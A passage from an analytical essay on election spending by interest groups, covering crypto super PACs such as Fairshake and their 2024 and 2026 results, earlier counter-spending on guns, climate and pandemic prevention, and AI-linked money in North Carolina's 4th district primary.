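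The money could have decided the race, but only on generous assumptions. At Vavreck, Sides and Warshaw's estimate of about $200 a vote in Senate races, $40 million would yield 200,000 votes, and Brown lost by about 206,000. The spending could account for nearly all of that gap only if the last advertisement worked as well as the first and Brown's supporters gave nothing extra in response. Trump also carried Ohio by 11 points, so Brown, who lost by less than four, could easily have lost without any crypto money.

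Legislators had to interpret the result without knowing any of this. They could see that a powerful chairman had opposed crypto, that the industry had spent $40 million, and that he had lost his seat. Moreno then joined the Banking Committee and, according to White, became one of the most aggressively pro-crypto members of the Senate.

### What the industry got from Congress

Trump signed the GENIUS Act on 18 July 2025. It sets federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The Senate had passed it by 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour (Fortune, 2025). The House passed it by 307 to 122, with 102 Democrats joining nearly all the Republicans, according to Manatt's *GENIUS Act Passes Congress; Big Bipartisan Support for Digital Asset Regulation* (2025).

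The simplest explanation, that crypto money had elected a friendlier Senate, is not enough on its own. White credits the industry's 2024 spending with at least six new pro-crypto senators, but the bill would still have had 62 votes if six senators had switched from yes to no. It needed 60 to get past a filibuster, so it could have lost eight of its 18 Democrats. If the money was decisive, it must also have moved several senators it hadn't helped to elect, presumably because they wanted the industry's support or feared its attacks.

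Mark Hays, a campaigner against crypto deregulation, told The Intercept (2025) that Democrats gave up a chance to demand more accountability partly because of the industry's campaign spending. The Intercept noted that many of those who supported the bill could face serious challenges in 2026 or 2028.

Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Break Everything*, examined which House Democrats voted for the bill. Each additional $1,000 a member had received from crypto interests was associated with 0.2% higher odds of a yes vote. An additional $100,000 would correspond to about 22% higher odds, or a rise from a 50% chance of voting yes to 55%. Conservative Democrats were also more likely to vote yes, as were members from districts with more rich or more Hispanic households. (Advocates had told Congress that stablecoins would make it cheaper to send money to relatives abroad.)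 The correlation doesn't show whether the money persuaded members or went to those who already agreed.

In their results, neither a member's margin of victory nor the district's presidential vote helped predict how the member voted on GENIUS. This fits badly with the idea that Democrats voted out of fear, because a member who had barely won the last election should fear a Fairshake attack more than one who had won easily. But it doesn't rule out deterrence, since Fairshake also attacks candidates in primaries, which gave members in safe seats a reason to fear it too.

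Crypto was gaining support in Congress before the 2024 winners took office. In May 2024 the Senate voted to overturn guidance that limited banks' ability to hold crypto, with the support of the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. House Democratic leaders then chose not to press their members to oppose a larger crypto bill. Fortune (2024) gave much of the credit to allies such as Patrick McHenry, the Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee. Fairshake had helped defeat Porter by then, so its money may also have played a part.

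By 2025 the industry had other advantages. Trump supported it, and his family had money in it. Crypto companies spent more than $2 million on lobbying over GENIUS, by White's count. The bill also appeared to ban interest on stablecoins, which Ferguson and colleagues think was a major reason banks did not fight it hard. The election money probably enlarged the Democratic vote for the bill, but no one knows whether it would have reached 60 votes without that money.

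The industry's next bill, the Clarity Act, would have set rules for most other digital assets. It passed the House in July 2025 with 78 Democratic votes, more than twice as many as expected, and both Gallego and Alsobrooks voted for it in the Senate Banking Committee in May 2026. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that the bill failed on the Senate floor on 15 September by 49 to 50, with every Democrat against it.

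Davis-Diver (2026) notes in *The Big Crypto Whiff*, published in the left-leaning American Prospect, that Democrats held together even though the industry kept threatening to repeat what it had done in Ohio. Jon Ossoff, who was up for re-election in Georgia, voted no, as did Gallego, who had benefited from $10 million of crypto support. Three Republicans opposed the bill over its possible effect on lending by community banks, and a fourth changed his vote for procedural reasons. Fairshake had more money than in 2024 and still faced no counter-PAC, but this time some senators were worried about the banks, and Trump's crypto dealings had made the industry toxic to many Democrats.

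### Ohio, Illinois and the wins of 2026

Brown ran again in 2026, in a special election for Ohio's other Senate seat. Crypto committees spent about $64 million to defeat him. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports more than $40 million for the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and another $24 million against Brown. The total was the most the industry had ever spent on one race, but Brown won decisively.

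Brown had softened on crypto before Fairshake's 2026 attack. His campaign told Axios that he accepted crypto as part of the economy and would "keep an open mind". If his 2024 defeat caused that change, Fairshake's earlier spending achieved something regardless of the 2026 result. But Fairshake then spent more against him than it had in 2024. Threats work best when those who give in are left alone, and other critics of crypto could reasonably conclude from Ohio that softening their position won't protect them.

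Fairshake had already done badly in Illinois in March. It spent more than $10 million against the lieutenant governor, Juliana Stratton, in the Democratic primary for the Senate, though she had little record on crypto. She told voters that an industry close to Trump was helping her Democratic rival, and won both the primary and the general election. Calcagno recommends her response as a model for other candidates, though Stratton was already a strong candidate and had the governor's endorsement. Fairshake also spent nearly $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, a state legislator who had supported regulation of crypto and AI, but he won his House primary. Another such legislator, Robert Peters, lost a House primary after Fairshake spent more than $800,000 against him.

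Some of the wins were substantial. In Nebraska, the network spent about $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent who came unexpectedly close to beating Senator Pete Ricketts. Ricketts sits on the Banking Committee and had voted for the Clarity Act. In Kentucky, crypto committees put nearly $8 million into the Republican Senate primary for Andy Barr, who won the primary and then the seat. In Houston, they helped Christian Menefee beat Al Green, a crypto sceptic, in a Democratic House primary. Duong puts the spending there at $6.4 million and adds that many observers had expected from the start that Menefee would win.

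### Why a 92% win rate means little

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told a newsletter that the network's side had won 86 of the 93 races it spent in, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) breaks down this record by how close each race was.

| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
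| Competitive, primaries included | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Competitive general elections only | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| All races, White's count | 84 of 92 | 91% |
| All races, Fairshake's count | 86 of 93 | 92% |

The two totals differ by only one race and two wins, perhaps because some races were still uncalled, or because the two sides have different ways of counting candidates who won a primary and then lost or withdrew. Fairshake's figure is therefore roughly accurate, but it can't show that the money worked.

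If Fairshake's spending had no effect and each competitive race was a coin toss, the candidates it backed would still be expected to win all 74 easy races and nine of the 18 competitive ones, or 83 of 92 (90%). They actually won 84, including 10 of the competitive races. This doesn't prove that the money was useless, since Fairshake may have backed some underdogs and 18 races are too few to detect a modest effect.

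A win rate also counts every race equally, whatever the committee spent on it. White's *Activity tagged "crypto lobby"* gives the example of a committee that spends $200,000 on each of nine candidates who are sure to win, and $64 million on one who loses. The committee can advertise a 90% win rate although it spent nearly all of its money on the loser. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent in 2026 went to the losing side.

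The label "competitive" could be abused if someone applied it after the results were known. According to Citation Needed's *Elections*, White's tracker avoids this for general elections by using ratings from about two weeks before the vote by the Cook Political Report, an independent forecaster. Deciding which primaries were competitive takes more judgement.

Spending on sure winners can be useful. It rewards legislators who have supported the industry, and it may get a committee's backers a meeting later. It also produces a high win rate to show undecided legislators. Fairshake claimed a 91% win rate after 2024 and presented it as proof that voters had been "clear". White (2026) notes in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that 27 of the 39 candidates Stand With Crypto endorsed that year had at least a 90% chance of winning. The AI committees make similar claims about their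 records.

### Losing without a matching opponent

Democrats won control of Congress in 2026 and took Senate seats in states as Republican as Texas and Kansas. Fairshake had spent about $75 million supporting Republicans and about $30 million supporting Democrats, so a swing that size was bound to hurt it. Brown's win is therefore weak evidence that crypto money has stopped influencing elections. Similarly, his defeat in 2024 was weak evidence that the money had influenced his race, because Ohio swung toward Republicans that year.

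The Illinois primaries are better evidence on this point because every candidate was a Democrat, so the swing between the parties can't explain who won. Fairshake's losses there show that a large sum can fail in the kind of race where campaign money usually matters most, but not that it usually fails. White found that crypto committees spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and that nearly two-thirds of it, $30.8 million, went to the winning side.

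The comparison is mildly discouraging for donors considering a counter-PAC. Crypto faced no matching opponent when it won the GENIUS Act or when it lost the Clarity Act and the Ohio race, so a rival committee can't explain the different outcomes. An industry can evidently lose a very expensive race without facing one, and its target can sometimes make the money a campaign issue at little cost. But crypto's record doesn't show what a rival would have added. If a committee had promised in early 2025 to defend critics of the GENIUS Act, some of the 18 Democrats who voted for it might have voted against it, and nine would have been enough to block the bill.

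The industry's threat remains. Crypto committees had raised roughly $260 million and spent about $170 million, which leaves some $90 million for future elections. The day after the election, Fairshake's spokesman, Geoff Vetter, told Lang and Price that members of Congress could either protect consumers and jobs or "fight progress".

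## Earlier counter-spending on guns, climate and pandemic prevention

No committee of Fairshake's size opposed crypto, but donors have tried to match or outspend an entrenched interest on other issues. Gun-control groups overtook the National Rifle Association (NRA) in election spending in 2018, and Congress passed a gun law four years later. The hedge fund billionaire Tom Steyer spent $74 million on climate change in 2014 and lost most of the races he spent on. In 2022 Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million on a House candidate who wanted to prevent pandemics, but the candidate got half as many votes as the winner.

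Nobody was spending money against pandemic prevention, so Protect Our Future wasn't really a counter-PAC. But some of its candidate's supporters now give to candidates who want AI regulation, and they have written frankly about what went wrong.

### Gun control overtakes the NRA

Gun-rights groups spent $19 for every dollar spent by gun-control groups in the 2016 election cycle, according to PolitiFact. Gun-control supporters had already begun to organise by then. Shannon Watts started Moms Demand Action as a Facebook group the day after the Sandy Hook school shooting in December 2012, according to Everytown's *Moms Demand Action volunteers reflect*. In 2014, the group joined with Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, to create Everytown for Gun Safety.

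In the 2018 midterms, Everytown and a group co-founded by former congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords spent at least $37 million on state and federal races, while the NRA spent at least $20 million. These figures, from Hakim and Shorey's *Gun Control Groups Eclipse NRA in Election Spending*, exclude spending that groups don't have to disclose. Axios' *How NRA spending shows the shifting midterms landscape* (2018) used federal filings and found a lower NRA total of $11 million, but a similar ratio, with the NRA spending about half as much as the gun control groups. Bloomberg's own super PAC spent about $60 million more, some of it on ads about guns.

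The NRA spent less than it had in the previous midterms, which is some evidence that counter-spending doesn't always provoke escalation. But it had other problems, including a steep fall in membership dues and a legal fight with New York's governor.

In 2018, Giffords' group spent nearly $5 million in four House districts whose Republican incumbents had "A" ratings from the NRA, and all four lost. Everytown spent $5 million on advertisements in 16 districts without Democratic incumbents, and its side won 15 of them. Fairshake did much worse in competitive races in 2026, but 2018 was a very good year for Democrats, especially in suburban districts like the four that Giffords' group chose, so many of the candidates the gun-control groups supported would have won anyway.

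The money may have mattered most in Colorado's 6th district. Its Republican congressman, Mike Coffman, had kept his seat even as the district voted for Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. According to WNPR, gun-control groups spent $2.7 million there in 2018, while the NRA spent $10,594 supporting Coffman. His opponent, Jason Crow, talked about guns at almost every campaign event and won. But the NRA spent so little that the race isn't evidence of what happens when both sides spend heavily.

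Both the NRA and Everytown said that about 80% of the candidates they endorsed had won, but these figures mean as little as Fairshake's 92%. The NRA also got two senators it wanted, Marsha Blackburn in Tennessee and Josh Hawley in Missouri.

### State laws and the 2022 federal law

Everytown at first spent its money mainly on ballot initiatives and state elections. An opinion piece from Bloomberg's side in The Hill explains that Congress wouldn't act after Sandy Hook, so the group copied the campaign for same-sex marriage, which won in 37 states before the Supreme Court settled the question. WHYY's *2018 brought a ‘tectonic shift’ in the gun control movement, advocates say* reports that advocates had won many new state laws by the end of that year. Much of the pressure for these laws came after the shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, that February. Within weeks, Florida's Republican-controlled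 legislature, which gun-control money hadn't elected, passed a law that lets courts take guns from people they judge dangerous.

The federal law, the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, passed in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. It provided $750 million over five years for crisis intervention, including state laws like Florida's, according to *The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act* from Rep. Levin's office. The law didn't ban any guns or require background checks on all sales. The Senate passed it 65 to 33, with 15 Republicans joining all 50 Democrats, according to Moms Demand Action's *Massive Victory for Gun Safety* (2022).

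Everytown claims a good deal of credit. Moms Demand Action's *Monumental Victory for Gun Safety* (2022) says that volunteers drove more than a million calls and messages to the Senate in the weeks before the vote, and that Everytown advised on the drafting. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who voted for the bill, reported ten calls in favor for every one against. Sandy Hook Promise, another group, led by parents of murdered children, says it worked side by side with the senators who negotiated the bill. The Texas Tribune's *How John Cornyn and the U.S. Senate defied 26 years of inaction* (2022) puts more weight on luck, citing an "improbable confluence of circumstances".

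The contrast between 2012 and 2022 is the best evidence that the gun-control movement mattered. Sandy Hook was as horrifying as Uvalde, but Congress passed no gun law in response, and the NRA then had no opponent of comparable size. By 2022 the NRA had one, and Congress passed a modest law after Uvalde. The NRA's own decline could also explain some of the difference.

The law is harder to connect to election spending. The bill needed at least ten Republican votes in the Senate, and gun-control groups had spent heavily to defeat Republicans in the House. Blackburn and Hawley both voted no. Of the 15 Republicans who voted yes, four were retiring and only two were up for re-election that year, so most had little to fear from either side's money in the short run. The 2018 results may still have helped by making the NRA look less dangerous. Everytown's president, John Feinblatt, said after that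 election that the NRA's grades had become "a scarlet letter" for many swing voters. But the phone calls and the help with drafting are more directly linked to the vote than the advertisements are.

### Steyer's climate campaign in 2014

Steyer gave more in 2014 than any other known donor. The Los Angeles Times' *Tom Steyer was biggest of mega-donors, analysis shows* (2014) compares him with two Republican donors, the casino owner Sheldon Adelson ($13.2 million) and the industrialist David Koch ($6.2 million). The comparison leaves out gifts to nonprofits that don't name their donors, so it can't show whether Steyer outspent the opponents of climate policy.

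Tom Steyer's super PAC, NextGen Climate Action, attacked Republicans over climate change in four Senate races (Iowa, Colorado, Michigan and New Hampshire) and three races for governor (Florida, Pennsylvania and Maine). The New Republic's *Tom Steyer* counts three wins, in Michigan, New Hampshire and Pennsylvania. *Conservative Wave Swamps Climate Change*, from the conservative site NewsBusters, uses OpenSecrets figures to show that 73% of the $30.8 million that went to these seven races supported losing candidates. Three wins may also overstate NextGen's effect. InsideSources counts only New Hampshire, on the grounds that Democrats were likely to win the other two races without Steyer's money.

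Some critics said Steyer had hurt his own candidates. The Washington Free Beacon's *Steyer Fundraising Goal Falls $40 Million Short* noted that polls improved for the Republican in six of the seven races after NextGen began advertising. That's weak evidence, because Republicans did well almost everywhere that autumn. The article's more damaging point is that Steyer set out to raise $50 million from other people and got only $10 million.

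Steyer told HuffPost that he was "not regretting a dime" (*Tom Steyer Claims Success In Very Expensive Effort*), and told NPR's Overby that the campaign had "heightened" the issue. His allies called 2014 the start of an effort that would take years. Ferguson argued in *For Big Spenders, Short-Term Losses Mask Long-Term Influence* (Brennan Center, 2014) that the spending had made Steyer one of the most politically influential billionaires in the country even though his candidates lost.

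Ferguson may be right about Steyer's influence, but a donor can become influential without his policy becoming more likely to pass. Analysts quoted at the time doubted that climate change had brought people to the polls. Steyer had said in April that he didn't see how anyone could look at elections without counting wins and losses.

Republicans took the Senate in the 2014 election. Congress passed no major climate law until the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022, which got no Republican votes. If Steyer's money made climate a higher priority for Democrats, he deserves some credit for the law, but after eight years and three more national elections it's impossible to say how much. His method also depended on Democrats winning. He gave Republican legislators no reason to change their position except the fear of losing, and in 2014 they mostly won.

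### Protect Our Future in Oregon

Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. In 2021 he and his brother Gabe unsuccessfully lobbied Congress to spend $30 billion on preparing for pandemics. They next tried a ballot measure in California and a super PAC to elect people who would put pandemics ahead of other issues, according to a Puck article excerpted on Election Law Blog. Bankman-Fried told Puck that there was little active resistance to the cause, and that "the default for everything is inaction".

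Protect Our Future raised $28.5 million in the 2022 cycle, according to ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac*. Time reports that Bankman-Fried supplied $27 million. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* shows that the committee's largest expense was $10,452,690 to support Carrick Flynn, one of nine Democrats running in Oregon's new 6th district.

Flynn grew up in Oregon, studied law at Yale, worked on risks from new technology and moved back in 2020. He had never held office. His main rival, Andrea Salinas, was a state representative who had worked for three members of Congress. Her endorsers included the state's largest labour union and the Oregon League of Conservation Voters (Stites and Brynelson, 2022, *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district*).

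The vote counts below come from Ballotpedia's *Oregon's 6th Congressional District election, 2022 (May 17 Democratic primary)*. The money figures come from *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| | Flynn | Salinas |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 13,052 (18.4%) | 26,101 (36.8%) |
| Outside money | $12.3M | $1.7M |
| Outside money per vote | $945 | $65 |
| Share of itemised donations from Oregon (mid-April) | 2.5% | 80% |

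The post applies a 2017 study by the political scientist Adam Bonica, who found that the candidate with more money usually wins a contested primary. By Bonica's figures, a candidate with Flynn's share of the money should have had about an 85% chance of winning. But Bonica studied money that candidates raise, and a candidate who raises a lot usually has a lot of supporters. Flynn's money came mostly from one man, so it was almost no evidence of his support in Oregon.

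### How the money became the story

Local reporters soon found out who was paying. Willamette Week's *Candidates for Oregon’s New Congressional Seat Agree on One Thing* (2022) reported that Flynn had rarely voted in Oregon. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reported that he had voted in two of the past 30 elections, and quoted a resident who called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". The candidates talked a lot about health care in interviews with OPB (2022), but outside spending dominated discussion of the race.

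In April the House Majority PAC, which is close to the Democratic leadership and rarely takes sides in competitive primaries, bought about $1 million of advertising for Flynn. Six of his eight rivals condemned this in a joint statement (VanderHart, 2022, *National Democrats appear to be picking a favorite*). At a press conference the next day, they said the district was not for sale (East Oregonian, 2022, *Democratic rivals say Oregon’s new congressional district is not for sale*). The committee told HuffPost that it was backing Flynn to help secure a Democratic majority. This was an odd explanation, because Joe Biden would have won the district by 13 points. A local Democratic organiser later pointed to filings showing that Bankman-Fried had given the committee $6 million shortly before it helped Flynn. The rivals had suspected something like this from the start, but nobody has shown that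 the two payments were connected.

BOLD PAC, the committee of Hispanic House Democrats, then began spending in support of Salinas on 21 April, nine days after the House Majority PAC's first spending. The journalist Matthew Yglesias thought Flynn had been unlucky, because BOLD PAC had few other promising candidates to support that year. Another commenter replied that BOLD PAC was plainly reacting to the money for Flynn. Both explanations could be right. If the reply is correct, the effort to help Flynn brought in more than $1 million for his strongest opponent.

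Protect Our Future began attacking Salinas in the last weeks. Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022) reports that it spent more than $800,000 on these attacks in the final days. One advertisement called her a drug company lobbyist. A forum user who checked the advertisement's sources found that one of her 11 lobbying clients in 2014 was a company that manages prescription drug benefits, and that the company gave her $250 in 2018. Several of Flynn's supporters said they were unhappy about the advertisement.

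Another committee, Justice Unites Us, spent almost $850,000 on canvassers for Flynn and presented itself as led by Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. Filings after the primary showed that all its money came from Protect Our Future.

### What Flynn's supporters concluded

Daniel Eth, who gave Flynn the legal maximum, published the best-known post-mortem, *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* (2022), within days. He blamed Flynn's lack of local connections and political experience more than the amount of money. He pointed out that Bankman-Fried had put $1 million or $2 million behind several more experienced candidates. Opponents called them tools of crypto too, but the charge mostly didn't stick.

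This comparison is inconclusive because those candidates had more experience as well as less of Bankman-Fried's money. Some readers replied that spending a record sum from a single donor had attracted the hostile coverage. A poll quoted in the comments on Eth's post found that 26% of voters viewed Flynn unfavourably, compared with only 7% for Salinas. But Flynn came second in a field of nine after starting almost unknown, and he could hardly have done that without advertising. The first few million dollars probably helped him, but the rest may have had no effect or even lost him votes.

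The local organiser, who had hosted a forum with Flynn, thought the advertisements had failed at the basic task of informing voters about him. Voters saw up to three in an hour of television and still asked her what he had done. She noted that his campaign filings listed fewer than ten Oregonian donors outside his family. She thought his supporters would have done more for pandemic prevention by approaching Salinas, who was likely to be in Congress anyway.

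One supporter estimated whether the spending had been a reasonable bet. He assumed that $13 million had raised Flynn's chance of winning the primary from 5% to 30%, and that the winner would have an 80% chance in November. A seat would then cost 13/(0.25 × 0.8), or about $65 million. Another commenter thought, judging by the result, that the money had raised Flynn's chance to only about 10%. That five-point gain would put the cost of a seat at about $325 million.

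The same supporter thought the spending could help even if the candidate lost. Other politicians would see that Bankman-Fried would spend millions on an unknown who cared about pandemics, and might take up the issue in the hope of getting help themselves. This resembles a counter-PAC's promise to legislators who fear an attack, and it works only while politicians expect the donor to have money at the next election.

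Several people also admitted they had kept doubts to themselves. A volunteer who had given the maximum had noticed the hostile press and the shortage of local donors, but said nothing in case it hurt Flynn's chances. One early donor, quoted in *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon*, might not have given if he had known that a super PAC would spend millions. Salinas's supporters had to find money to answer the attacks, and *To those who contributed to Carrick Flynn in Oregon CD 6* complains that this left them short before a close general election, which she won.

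Some of these lessons influenced donations in the AI races. In *Coming Around To Political Donations*, jefftk (2026) writes that Flynn lost "not for lack of funding", and now looks for candidates who have already won local office. jefftk donated to Alex Bores, a sitting state legislator who met that test.

### After FTX collapsed

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after using customers' money to support its sister companies. A jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. *Before FTX collapse, founder poured millions into pandemic prevention* (Diamond, 2022) estimates that he, his brother Gabe and their network had spent at least $70 million on preventing pandemics since October 2021. Most of that work stopped as soon as FTX collapsed. Gabe resigned as head of the brothers' lobbying group, which had employed at least 26 lobbyists.

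People with no involvement in election campaigns also lost money. The team running FTX's charitable fund resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay grants it had promised (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022, *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried's 'effective altruism' mindset for FTX troubles*). The news organisation ProPublica returned $1.6 million meant for reporting on pandemics and ended a $5 million grant (ProPublica, 2022).

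The collapse also revived doubts about what the election money had been for. *Protect Our Future's Crypto Politics* links 16 of the PAC's 27 candidates to crypto, but its test was loose and counted membership of a relevant congressional committee as a link. Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm, said he believed fairly small sums could buy a lot of influence. Nearly 200 elected officials had taken his contributions, according to *The Sam Bankman-Fried trial could have been much worse for Washington, D.C* (Roberts, 2023). Those who had welcomed his support now had a reason to distance themselves from him.

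There is less sign that the bankruptcy hurt pandemic legislation itself. Weeks later, in December 2022, Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. The act provided far less than the $30 billion the brothers had wanted, but they had already failed to get that money before the bankruptcy.

### Time, members, local ties and a familiar issue

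| | Gun control | NextGen Climate | Protect Our Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ten years from Sandy Hook to the federal law | First midterm campaign | Nine months from launch to FTX's collapse |
| Members | Nearly 10 million supporters, by its own count | Mostly one donor | Mostly one donor, with volunteers from one movement |
| Candidates' local ties | Strong in the best-known races | Mostly established politicians | Weak in Flynn's case |
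| Issue | Already important to many voters | Known, but few voted on it | Known after COVID-19, but not a main issue in the race |

The gun-control groups had the advantage on all four points, so the comparison can't show which point mattered most. They also had the most time to succeed.

Most of NextGen's candidates were well known in their states, so a lack of local ties can't explain its losses. Local ties matter more in a primary, where an unfamiliar candidate with a rich backer is easy to attack. The AI committees mostly avoided this problem in 2026 by supporting incumbents.

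Voters already cared about guns before the 2018 advertisements began. Guns ranked third among voters' concerns in one national poll that year and sixth in another. AI ranked 29th in 2026, so AI safety advocates are closer to Steyer's position than to Everytown's. Steyer's $74 million didn't make climate change an election-deciding issue in a single year, and AI safety donors have spent less.

Members helped Everytown in ways that paid advertising couldn't. They called senators while the bill was in doubt, and one of them, Lucy McBath, whose son had been shot dead, won a House seat in Georgia. They also made the group less dependent on Bloomberg, who supplied about a third of its budget. Both AI networks began with a few very large gifts.

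Advocates can't choose when a shooting, a pandemic or an AI accident will make legislators willing to act, so their organizations need to last until one does. Everytown had been working for eight years when the Uvalde shooting gave it a chance to make progress in the Senate. By contrast, Protect Our Future had only $334,468 left at the end of 2022.

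## North Carolina's 4th district, March 2026

Protect Our Future did better in North Carolina than in Oregon. In 2022 it spent a little over $1 million to help Valerie Foushee, a state senator running for the House in the district around Durham and Chapel Hill. A super PAC of the pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC added $2.1 million, according to The American Prospect (2026). Foushee won the Democratic primary by nine points over Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner. The two ran against each other again on 3 March 2026, when Foushee's largest outside backer was Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of the Public First network. In the last days of the campaign, Allam told voters that the AI industry was paying for Foushee's advertisements. Foushee won by 1,172 votes.

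The local paper INDY Week's list of outside groups in the race doesn't include Leading the Future, so Jobs and Democracy PAC was offsetting spending by progressive groups and a new committee called American Priorities, not industry money. American Priorities was itself a kind of counter-PAC, since its founders wanted to answer AIPAC's spending in Democratic primaries.

### How far the candidates differed on AI

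In December 2025 the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, made Foushee a co-chair of a new party commission on AI, along with Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer. She also sat on the House Science Committee. At a candidate forum before the primary, she said she didn't want Congress to "preempt what a local government decides for itself", as quoted in The Downballot's *The first high-profile primary test for House Democrats looms next week*. She was talking about data centres, but her view was close to the network's position on state AI laws.

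Allam's message on AI was mostly about data centres and the industry's money. A developer wanted to build a 190-acre data centre near Apex, and hundreds of residents were organising against it. Allam opposed the project and supported Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal for a national moratorium on new data centres. Foushee at first took no side on the project. By the time of the vote she did not support it but thought local leaders should decide, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*.

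The candidates' votes in Congress would probably have been much the same. An INDY Week reporter quoted by Ballotpedia's *North Carolina's 4th Congressional District election, 2026 (March 3 Democratic primary)* expected no dramatic difference in their voting records. A supporter of a national moratorium seems very unlikely to vote to strike down state AI laws at the industry's request. A moratorium would also slow AI development more than any of the aims Anthropic shared with Public First Action, so donors who mainly fear that AI is moving too fast might even have preferred Allam.

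The candidates differed more in what they could do besides vote. Foushee already had a post that let her shape her party's AI policy, while a first-term member would have needed years to get one. This best explains the network's interest in her. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, noted that the network was also spending $300,000 on advertisements for Gottheimer. Two of the three Democrats leading the commission were therefore benefiting from a network partly funded by an AI company, which he thought at least suggested a conflict of interest.

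### $1.6 million in the last ten days

Until late February, nearly all the outside money was on Allam's side.

| Outside spending by | For Foushee | For Allam | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | $0.1M | Over $1M | INDY Week |
| 22 February | About $0.4M | Over $1M | The Downballot |
| 27 February | About $2.4M | About $1.8M | Calculated from Leslie and Kingdollar |
| 2 March | About $2.4M | About $2.1M | Leslie and Kingdollar |

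Jobs and Democracy PAC made its first purchases around the weekend of 21 February and had spent about $1.6 million by the end of the month, more than three times what Foushee's campaign had spent by 11 February. Another $600,000 came from Article One, a committee with no known link to AI. Foushee had pledged the previous August not to take AIPAC's money, but Allam's allies suspected Article One of passing it on, because a large donor to a related fund had also given to pro-Israel groups. A committee affiliated with the Congressional Black Caucus supplied most of the remaining outside money.

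American Priorities spent about $1.1 million for Allam. Most of her other help came from Justice Democrats and Leaders We Deserve, which the activist David Hogg runs. In *Last-minute money boosts Allam in NC-04 Dem primary, but Foushee holds edge* (2026), Leslie and Kingdollar count $278,500 of new spending over the final weekend, all for Allam. The total of nearly $4.5 million broke the state record for a congressional primary, which the same two candidates had set in 2022.

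Both candidates said they wanted to overturn *Citizens United*, and each attacked the other's backers. Foushee's website had a "red box", a public notice that campaigns use to suggest messages to super PACs without talking to them. The notice criticised the "dark money" behind Allam. Within days, Foushee had help from a committee that gets most of its money from a nonprofit with undisclosed donors.

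### The advertisement about Iran

Allam began attacking the AI money as soon as it arrived. At a press conference in Apex, she said the industry was "so concerned with cleaning up their image" that it got involved in the race. The United States and Israel then began bombing Iran on 28 February, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Anthropic's model, Claude, in the strikes.

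Allam released her last advertisement on 2 March, the day before the vote. Her campaign published the script in *Nida Allam Releases Final Ad of Election* (2026). In it, she condemned the bombing of a school in Iran and told voters to expect nearly $2 million of advertisements for her opponent, paid for by "the same AI corporation who powered Trump's attacks on Iran". According to NOTUS's *Iran Is the Closing Message in a Contested Democratic Primary*, the campaign planned to air the advertisement three times that night during a basketball game between Duke and North Carolina State.

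The advertisement left out several facts. According to Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic had refused to loosen its limits on military use of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk hours before the bombing began. Foushee opposed the strikes and had cosponsored a resolution to limit the president's war powers. She had also just criticised Anthropic, whose money was supposedly buying her support. In *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic* (2026), which her office issued on 26 February, she objected to the Pentagon's demands but also called reports that Anthropic was retreating from its safety commitments "deeply troubling".

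If Public First Action kept to Anthropic's ban on using its gift in federal elections, none of the company's money paid for Foushee's advertisements. But Anthropic revealed the ban only in April, so in March reporters and voters had good reason to see Jobs and Democracy PAC as Anthropic's super PAC. The company took the blame for spending it says it had forbidden. If Anthropic had published the terms in February, Foushee would have had at least a partial answer.

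Allam conceded on 4 March. "The AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress," she wrote. Other progressives repeated the accusation. An opinion piece in The Nation (2026) described the committees linked to OpenAI and Anthropic as representing rival billionaires in the same industry, all opposed to candidates like Allam. The network's safety message did not distinguish it from Leading the Future for these critics, many of whom want stricter AI rules than the network does.

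### Did the money save Foushee?

Foushee got 61,779 votes (49.2%) to Allam's 60,607 (48.2%), and a third candidate got 3,275. Foushee's margin was 1,172 votes, so the $1.6 million decided the race if it gained her at least one net vote for every $1,365. Vavreck, Sides and Warshaw's estimate for Senate races, about $200 a vote, would imply a gain of 8,000 votes, nearly seven times her margin. Their estimate comes from general elections, and advertising usually has a larger effect in primaries.

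The simple contest model, in which a candidate's chance of winning equals her side's share of the spending, gives a similar result. If we include the candidates' own spending up to 11 February, Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending raised Foushee's share from about a third to a little over half. The model leaves out an incumbent's other advantages, such as the support Foushee had from the state's governor and his predecessor, so it probably exaggerates her risk of losing.

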